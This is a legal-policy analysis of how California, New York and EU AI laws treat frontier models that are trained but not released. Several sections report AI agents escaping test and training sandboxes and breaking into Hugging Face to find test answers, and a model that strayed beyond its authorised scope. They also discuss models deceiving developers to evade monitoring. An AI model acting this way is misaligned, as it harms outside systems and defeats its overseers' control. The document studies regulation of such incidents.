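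California's new whistleblower protection has two limits that matter for a withheld model. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety tester, but probably not the engineer who keeps the training cluster running, who would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also would not cover a tester who reported only that the model existed, with no evidence of danger or of a violation, because a company breaks no rule in California merely by training a very powerful model without disclosing it.

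The protection is strong for the employees it covers. For example, if an employee shows that a report was a contributing factor in a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee can also ask a court for an immediate order, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained and quarterly reports to directors and officers, except those accused in the complaint. The state learns nothing from this channel unless the employee also reports outside the company.

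New York left whistleblower protections out of the final version of its act. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, but it may not protect someone who reports a model still in development, because it is disputed whether the Act applies to such a model yet.

### When the authority asks

An authority can send an information request without knowing which models a company has, but it must know which company to ask. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over documentation and anything else needed to show compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought and set a deadline. A company asked to list every model it had trained but not released could object that the Act did not yet cover them.

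SB 53 gives California no such power, but the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can issue subpoenas, and his dealings with OpenAI show that these may produce little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges in a lawsuit that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. No court has tested these allegations. If the figures are right, the state learned of more than 50 incidents only because it was already investigating a well-known one.

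### What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it

A regulator can learn of an incident without already knowing about the model, because the developer has to report it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also let members of the public report, which could help when the victim of an attack discovers it before the developer does. Both laws require a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Members of the public will often be unable to explain why the event qualifies or say whether it was associated with internal use.

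| Regime | Kind of event | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay |
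| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer that discovered a reportable cyberattack by its own model at noon on 1 March 2027 would have to report it by about noon on 4 March in New York, 6 March under the Code and 16 March in California.

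These periods start when the developer discovers the event or becomes aware of its model's part in it, so a company that monitors its models poorly has longer to report. Anthropic discovered only after reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. SB 53 does not expressly require such a review, although a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies incidents. Johnson says that METR, the evaluation organisation, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

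### SB 53 applied to the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI has said the agents ran mainly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

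If this model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it counts as a frontier model. OpenAI would then have to report the break-in to California only if it fits at least one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in SB 53.

This clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". The press accounts describe an attack on another company's systems and mention no injury. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's own weights to a server abroad, the theft alone would not have met the clause.

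*Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".* The conduct fits this category better than the damage. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But nobody has estimated the damage at Hugging Face to be anywhere near the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Bonta could argue that the word "harm" has no minimum, so any damage is enough once the dangerous conduct has happened. That reading is strained, because a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised when nobody is hurt.

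OpenAI did lose control, but the clause on loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" applies only if someone is injured or killed. The clause has no exception for evaluations, so if the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured, OpenAI would have had to report it even though it was only running a test.

One clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause can apply even if no one is hurt, but it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply. A developer would reply that a test of hacking skill naturally invites attempts to get round controls. It is harder to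 say whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all, because an agent can get round a control without misleading anybody. If the agents disguised what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring, the clause could well apply.

On the public facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the best-known AI incident of the year to California, and the only serious argument that it did rests on the fourth clause. The legislature narrowed the law on purpose. The California State Assembly's analysis lists a late amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This also limits the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred, so a developer that saw a deadly accident coming, with nobody yet hurt and no deception by the model, would have no duty to warn anyone under this section.

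The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required a report of the break-in, because its 72-hour rule covered models that acted without a user's request and raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. New York's law will not close the gap because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its shorter deadline will bring reports sooner but not many more of them.

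A later episode raises different questions under the fourth clause. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, and that the run continued for another two hours although OpenAI had detected the behaviour within minutes. A training run is not an evaluation, so the exclusion does not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, and a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence of such an increase.

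### The same break-in under EU rules

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in might count as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice is clearer, because its deadlines expressly apply to serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

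Whether either company owed a report depends on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several lawyers think the exemption covers the tests. The Commission takes a different view, according to an official quoted by Punto Informatico, who said that it would not apply the rules during the test phase but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

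That position makes practical sense but has little support in the text. The Act applies to providers that supply models on the market, and a model that hacks into a company has not been supplied to it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI believed its agents were in a sealed environment.

The Commission has a better argument for at least part of the event. Only one of the two models OpenAI was testing was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the other was already on the EU market in July, the exemption no longer applied to it, and the duty to assess and reduce its risks continued for as long as OpenAI kept working on it. The same would be true of the unreleased model if OpenAI had built it from the same pre-training run as a product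 on sale, because the Commission treats such versions as one model.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of the incidents before the public knew, whether or not the companies had a duty to do so, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. Both companies sell in Europe and expect to deal with the Commission for years, so they had more reason to report the incidents than a company with no European business would.

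### What the authorities did next

On 29 August the AI Office also sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most of the office's work concerns models already on the market.

The office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic gave it voluntarily were insufficient. Its questions to them covered security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on the companies' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the developers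 have changed their risk assessments since.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said that formal proceedings may follow in December or January, and that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If either company contested a case on that basis, the dispute about duties during development would go before the EU's courts. When Bloomberg published the article, the Commission had announced neither proceedings nor a breach.

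In the United States, state officials first acted under general law, when a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" an experimental model. Under SB 53 this was not a release, because OpenAI never made the model available to a third party for use, so the break-in triggered no transparency report.

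*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

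None of these press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, although the act allows at least two that do not depend on the definition of an incident. A large developer must follow its own framework, which has to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. It must also not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave false assurances about its testing controls. Bonta may prefer general law partly because SB 53 provides only fines for these violations, while the older laws let him ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models.

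Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, responded on 4 September by calling for a step those laws do not require. They asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with independent verification, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the framework as a replacement for government action.

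### Sanctions for a company that sells nothing

The American fines depend on whether a company that keeps its model to itself sells other things or sells nothing, like a laboratory funded by investors.

| Sanction | Limit or form | Effect on a company with no sales |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fine | $1 million per violation | None, unless its affiliates' revenue exceeds $500 million |
| RAISE Act fine, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, on the same condition |
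| California's general law | $2,500 per violation and defendant; court orders to change conduct | Applies if the conduct endangers the public |
| EU fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to €15 million, if the company is a provider |
| EU information request or model evaluation | Fines for refusing or misleading | Applies, if the company is a provider |
| EU demand to reduce risks | Fines for failing to comply | Applies, if the company is a provider |
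| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | Removal from the market | None |

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so an investor-funded laboratory with no revenue could hide even a fatal accident without risking a penalty under the act. A trading firm with $2 billion in revenue and a private model would be fully liable. The $1 million limit is small for such a firm, and Bonta's suit could bring in even less. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued, the fines would total $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger total, but in either case an order to change testing practices would probably matter more to OpenAI.

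If a provider's answers to an information request are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model, and the Commission can then demand that the provider reduce the risks. These powers work even on a model that the company keeps on its own servers. The Commission's most drastic powers, recalling a model or banning its sale, have no effect on a withheld model, though they might still put pressure on a company that sells other models in Europe.

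The Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, which weakens its case over the July break-in. Its case would be stronger if it relied on failures that continued after that date, or on the episode of 20 September.

The EU's amendments of July 2026, known as the digital omnibus, did not change this scale of fines, but they gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. This could help with oversight of internal use, because one authority instead of two would supervise a coding agent and the model inside it. According to Mondaq, the office can supervise these systems by sending a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a request by formal decision, where an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. To send either kind, the office still needs to know that the company has built something it should ask about.

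## What each law asks of a model that is trained and withheld

A developer can withhold a model by abandoning the training run, locking away the finished weights, letting only its own staff use the model, or sharing it with a few partners. The model's effects can still spread without a release if someone steals the weights or if the developer uses the model to train another one that it sells.

Three models from 2026 show how companies limit or withhold access to models they have trained. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and published mathematics written by another model it had not released.

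### The six cases

The table applies the laws to the model that the hypothetical developer trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and planned to sell in America and Europe, assuming the company counts as a large frontier developer and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. "Settled" means the legal text leaves little room for argument, and "disputed" means the answer depends on a contested reading. No court appears to have ruled on any of the six cases.

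| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) would have required | EU AI Act | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run abandoned on day 45 | Settled: all eight preconditions before day 1. Disputed: anything afterwards | Disputed: notice, risk assessment and security until the developer gives up | Disputed: framework during the run |
| Finished model, stored and never used | Settled: the preconditions, yearly audits and incident reports | Disputed: notice, risk assessment and security | Settled: framework, including security for the weights; no transparency report |
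| Used only by its developer | Settled: risk assessment, safeguards and a signed statement; no use at all if the risk is unreasonable | Disputed: all the launch duties, if staff in the Union use it | Settled: framework, and confidential summaries of any risk assessment. Disputed: when use becomes "extensive" |
| Shared with selected partners | Settled: the same checks and the same ban | Settled if a partner uses it for its own work in the Union: all the launch duties. Disputed for evaluators | Settled: transparency report if partners use it for their own work. Disputed: access that mixes testing and use |
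| Weights stolen | Settled: report within 72 hours if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | Disputed: report within five days under the Code | Settled: no incident report unless the theft leads to death or injury |
| Never released, but used to train a released successor | Settled: the same checks as for the developer's own use | Settled: duties for a successor above 10^25 FLOP. Disputed: duties for the parent | Settled: framework for the parent; transparency report only for a successor above 10^26 FLOP |

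In all six cases, New York also requires a large developer to have its disclosure statement on file before it develops a model in the state.

### A run that stops halfway

Suppose the developer abandons the run on day 45, after using about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have required the most work in this case, because the company would already have secured its systems, built a shutdown capability and published its safety protocol. But the bill defined a covered model by its training computation, and this model never reached 10^26 FLOP, so the developer could probably have sold it half-trained without assessing it.

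The awkward drafting of California's SB 53 matters most in this case. On the better reading, the law covers the developer from day 1 because the developer intended to use more than 10^26 FLOP. On the strict reading, no frontier model ever existed, so the duties that concern frontier models never began. Once the developer abandons training, it has neither used that much computation nor intends to, so the law no longer seems to cover it unless it has another large model. It could then sell the half-trained model without a transparency report.

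The same sale in the EU would trigger every duty for systemic-risk models, because 7.8 × 10^25 operations is almost eight times the European threshold. If the developer shelves the half-trained model instead, it is disputed whether a company that has sold nothing is a provider. Either way, on the Commission's reading, the developer should have sent its notice in January, before the run began.

### A finished model in storage

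SB 1047 would not have required a developer to assess a model it kept in storage, because the assessment was due before use or release. The developer would still have needed an independent audit every year. The bill set no end date for the audits and defined the developer as whoever performed the initial training, so even deleting the weights might not have ended the duty. The developer would also have had to keep records for as long as the model was available plus five years, which gives no clear period for a model that was never available.

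SB 53 is simpler. The company must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, and it must follow what it describes. If it does not use the model internally, it has nothing to summarise for the state.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on Huxiu, Zhang Ying reads the Act's definitions together and concludes that its duties presuppose a model on the market, which leaves a structural gap for unreleased ones. Zhang expects lawmakers to fill it with some kind of "quasi-provider" status. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Andrš has the stronger case when staff in Europe use the model, though Zhang's reading is closer to the text when the weights are stored unused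 in Texas.

GPT-6.1 Astra may belong in this row or the next. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A company can still use a model internally after shelving its release, and the article does not make clear whether OpenAI's engineers still use this one.

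SB 53 lets OpenAI decide whether to keep GPT-6.1 Astra for internal work despite those test results, provided that OpenAI follows its own framework. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, SB 1047 would have let OpenAI keep testing it but not use it to write software.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may change very little about OpenAI's obligations in the EU. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, as the name suggests, and has put GPT-6 Astra on the European market, the Commission would treat the two as a single model already on that market. OpenAI would then have to keep assessing the risks of the shelved version too.

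### Publishing what an unreleased model writes

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model that nobody outside the company could use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors.

Publishing the manuscripts was almost certainly not a deployment under SB 53, because someone who downloads a proof cannot use, copy or modify the model that wrote it, or combine that model with other software.

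The distinction is less clear than it looks, though, because a customer who pays for API access also receives only output. But the customer also chooses what the model works on. Outsiders are not using the model if OpenAI's staff choose the problems, but mathematicians who could send in problems and get proofs back would be using it in every practical sense, even if an employee relayed the messages. New York's definition is the same.

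The result is similar under the EU Act, though it takes more steps to reach. The clause on output used in the Union may apply, since European mathematicians presumably read the papers, but it triggers only the rules for AI systems, few of which would affect a program that proves theorems. The duties for general-purpose models apply only if the model is placed on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, that could include OpenAI selling proofs as a service, because the model would then be essential to providing a service to others.

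SB 1047 would have treated the manuscripts quite differently, because it would have exempted a developer from the duties that applied before use only if the purpose was "exclusively related to" training, evaluation or legal compliance. OpenAI could call the proofs a test of the model's ability, but it also offered them as contributions to mathematics, so evaluation was not their exclusive purpose. OpenAI would therefore have owed the same assessment, safeguards and signed statement as for a public release.

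### Access for selected partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to about 50 companies and organisations that run critical infrastructure, including Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *EU in Gesprächen mit Anthropic*. It called the programme Project Glasswing and limited access because the model is skilled at attacking software. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Mythos completed an average of 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

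Whether this was a deployment in California depends on why the partners had access, because SB 53 exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way for key organisations to test the model's capabilities, while CMS describes a group formed to deal with the vulnerabilities Mythos found. CMS's description fits the participants better, since a bank joins to repair its own software and anything it learns about Mythos is incidental. On that reading, Anthropic deployed the model in April and owed a transparency report by then if it trained Mythos with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic published a long system card, so whether this counted as a deployment probably made little difference to what it disclosed.

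Whether a model is placed on the EU market also depends on where the partners use it. In April the Commission described Anthropic's cybersecurity models as "not yet available in the EU", according to CNA's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But a company such as JPMorgan Chase has staff in several European countries. If Anthropic's terms let those staff run Mythos on the bank's code from Frankfurt, Anthropic has supplied the model for use in the EU, wherever the contract was signed. To stay clearly off the EU market, Anthropic would have to limit access to staff outside the EU.

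When Amazon fixes a flaw that Mythos found, its European customers receive safer software, but the software does not contain Mythos. The Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market when a company builds it into a product sold there, and supplying a bug report does not do that.

CMS suggests that Anthropic could also rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Glasswing probably does not count as that. It is doubtful that the exemption applies, because the partners were looking for real flaws in software that people depend on, and that work is hard to see as mainly a test of the model.

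Partner-only access can also be seen as a way of complying with the EU's rules. The lawyer Kuśmierz (2026), in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, points out that the guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and limits on publishing weights. Anthropic did much of this. If a company sells in Europe, these steps reduce the risk from a model the rules already cover, but a company that admits no one in Europe may avoid coverage by taking them.

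### Official statements on Mythos Preview and the EU Act

The most direct official statement came on 17 April from Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman. CNA reports him saying that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice, which obliged it to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". He was referring to an obligation under the voluntary Code, and did not say that Anthropic had placed the model on the Union market.

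Later statements sounded firmer but did not settle the point. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said the Commission was examining the possible effects in light of EU policy and law. On 7 May Regnier insisted that Anthropic had to give the Commission assurances and reduce the risks of its services, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He added that access was not the issue, since the EU could respond to such risks under its laws.

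In the same month, though, the Commission was asking for access to Mythos and had tried for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office, according to Schaefer (2026), *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Regnier said that once the office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

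In a debate about Mythos on 6 May, the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would be able to access models for evaluation from 2 August, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

Schaefer notes that by mid-May the Commission had not used its power to classify Mythos as a systemic-risk model. Classification would have resolved little, because the resulting duties fall on a provider. CMS sees little doubt that Mythos would qualify, but asks whether the EU had any authority over it.

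At the end of May, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a place in Glasswing. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had not yet led to effective access, following a US government export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By 10 September ENISA had access to a later model, Mythos 5, three months after selected partners got it, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports.

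ENISA's access may have placed Mythos 5 on the EU market. ENISA is in the Union, Anthropic is a business, and the Act counts free supply. If ENISA uses the model to find flaws in European systems, the supply looks much like a first making available, and all the launch duties would have been due when access began. Anthropic could answer that ENISA is only evaluating the model. If the access does count, a developer that refuses a European agency has fewer duties under the Act than one that cooperates. Giving the AI Office access for an official evaluation should not have this effect, since the office would be inspecting the model rather than using it.

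### Stolen weights

Suppose a thief copies the hypothetical developer's weights from storage and the developer notices the next morning. SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, as the theft of a model that helps people make weapons would.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model unless the theft results in death or bodily injury, and New York's definition will follow California's. A developer that never released the model may also have told the public nothing about it. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have a powerful model while only the thieves and the company know. If the company's security fell short of its own framework, it has broken the law, but the state can't enforce the law until it learns of the violation.

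A signatory of the EU's Code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. Regnier's statement about Mythos suggests that the Commission would expect such a report even for a model not offered in Europe. The Act itself requires reports only from providers, so it is unclear whether the developer of such a model, who may not count as a provider, has to report.

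If a thief posts a model's weights online, the developer has not released the model. Deployment in California and New York means making a model available, and placing on the market in the EU means supplying it, neither of which the developer has done. No developer would therefore have to report on the model's abilities, even though anyone could download it. A company that built the stolen model into a product for Europeans might become its provider, much as a company does when it builds in a model whose licence excludes the EU.

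### A parent that never leaves the building

Companies already use their models to build new ones. Pistillo cites a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog which says that existing Claude models help develop future generations. Models can help in two ways, which have very different legal effects.

Suppose the hypothetical developer keeps its 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP model in-house and uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a successor for sale. The second run takes 23 days on the same cluster and costs about a quarter of the parent model's $216 million. The developer can train the successor from scratch on text the parent generated, or continue training from the parent's weights.

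| | Successor trained on the parent's output | Successor trained from the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that counts | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| SB 1047 | Successor not covered | New covered model, because the fine-tuning exceeds 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties for the successor; parent disputed | Commission treats parent and successor as one model, now on the market |
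| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No transparency report for the successor | Transparency report when the successor is released |

The larger gap is in the first column. The successor may inherit many of the parent's capabilities, yet customers in California would get the successor without any transparency report under SB 53. The state would learn about the parent only from the confidential summaries, and only if the developer had assessed the risk of using the parent.

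SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess the parent before using it to write training data for a different model, because that use is not "exclusively related to" the parent's own training. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have used the parent this way. Oddly, the bill would not have applied to the successor, because its definition of a derivative covers copies, and a model trained from scratch on another's output is not a copy.

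In the EU, the successor is well above the threshold and is subject to the full set of duties. Its technical documentation must cover the training data, so the AI Office could learn from it that a stronger, unreleased model wrote some of that data. The parent's status is unclear. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when internal processes essential to a product rely on it, and the developer could hardly have made this product without the parent. But the parent's work was finished before the product existed, and the guidelines do not cover this case. The parent should still matter for signatories of the Code, because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk.

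### What a developer saves by withholding

SB 1047 would have reduced a developer's obligations only while a trained model went unused. The developer would not have needed the risk assessment, the safeguards for use or the signed statement, but it would still have needed the preparations before training and the audits. Once its own engineers started working with the model, it would have had to meet nearly all the requirements for a public release, so it would have had no legal reason to prefer secret use to open sale.

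The EU Act gives developers an incentive to keep a model out of Europe. The hypothetical developer could launch in the United States in September, cancel its European launch in December, and avoid having to produce the training summary, Model Report and documentation or appoint a European representative. On the narrowest reading, it would have no obligations, and even the January notice would not have been required. On the Commission's reading, it would still have had to give notice, assess risks and secure the model while it intended to sell in Europe. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI would gain less by withholding a model, because its other models keep it under the AI Office's supervision.

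In California, a developer that keeps its model in-house describes the risks in a confidential summary instead of publishing a transparency report. The report costs little to write compared with a $216 million training run, but publishing it gives rivals, journalists and the Attorney General claims to check. Partner-only access requires the same report as a release to millions of users, even if the only partner is one law firm or bank.

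These savings are unlikely to decide whether a company sells a model it spent $216 million to train. CMS expects shareholders and competitors to push developers towards release, and considers SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation hardly a deterrent. The EU can't reward restraint with easier approval either, because it doesn't require approval for these models. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the Act requires an assessment before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It adds that OpenAI soon announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with far fewer restrictions than Mythos.

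Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). A developer that followed this advice would avoid its launch duties in Europe and its transparency report in California, but its model could still be stolen or break out of a test.

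The smallest companies avoid the most obligations by withholding a model. If a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue trains a model in California and shares it with nobody, the state requires it only to report incidents, keep its statements about catastrophic risk truthful and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for violating any of these requirements.

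## Arguments for attaching duties to training or to release

California, New York and Illinois ask little of a developer before training and require most of their public disclosure at release. The European Union reaches back to the planning stage for companies that mean to sell there. Which approach is better depends on when a model becomes dangerous, when anyone can tell, and how companies react to the rule. People who want duties to begin at training usually rely on four premises:

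1. A model can cause serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. A developer knows in advance roughly how much computation a run will use, and computation is a fair first guide to danger.
3. Outsiders can observe a run that large.
4. Some precautions work only if they are in place before training produces anything worth stealing.

The arguments for attaching duties to training support the view that at least some duties should begin with the training run or the plan for it, which leaves room for other duties at release. Harm before release and the need for early precautions are reasons to act early, while the premises about computation and observation show only that a law could act early in practice.

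### Harm before release

In July, OpenAI agents running mainly on an internal research model broke into Hugging Face, which is good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that models in internal use can become dangerously capable before they are released to the public.

A defender of release triggers can answer that the damage was far less than the catastrophes these laws describe, and that a test affects a few systems while a product reaches millions of people. The break-in also happened while OpenAI was testing models, not training them, so a law that applied from testing or internal use onward would have covered it without regulating the training run.

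The damage stayed small because the agents were apparently looking for test answers, and keeping the model unreleased did nothing to limit it. Training and testing also overlap. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run in September. The year's events therefore support the premise that a model can cause harm before release. They are much weaker evidence that training itself is the dangerous stage, and no evidence either way about mass casualties.

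### Computation as a guide to danger

The EU's notice requirement already depends on developers being able to forecast a run's computation. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less computation with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. Deliberately scoring badly on a particular benchmark would be much easier.

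The weakness of a computation threshold is that it measures risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more computation reduces a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and the looseness compounds. For illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected computation to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5.

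Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that the link between training computation and ability has already weakened. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly fell short of SB 1047's threshold. Such models also do better with more computation per question, which a count of training computation does not include. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume these runs will keep growing.

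Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation. At the top of that range, the hypothetical developer's smaller model, pre-trained with 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, could perform like one trained with about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The threshold can also come to cover too many companies. Heim and Koessler report that the price of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.1 years. The invented developer's $216 million run would cost about $108 million after about two years and $54 million after about four, so rules that lawmakers wrote for the leading developers would gradually apply to companies well behind them.

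Training computation also gets harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what a law should do about a model that keeps learning after release, since all the computation that serves its customers might count as training. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a better design, which the developer uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines settle many questions about what to count, but they don't settle these two.

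These weaknesses make the threshold a bad basis for a burdensome duty, but it is a tolerable basis for a light one, such as the EU's notice requirement. The public accounts of the 2026 break-ins do not give the training computation of the models involved, so the incidents are not evidence for or against the threshold.

### Whether anyone could see the run

Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Caputo thinks regulators can tell which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources that large pre-training runs need.

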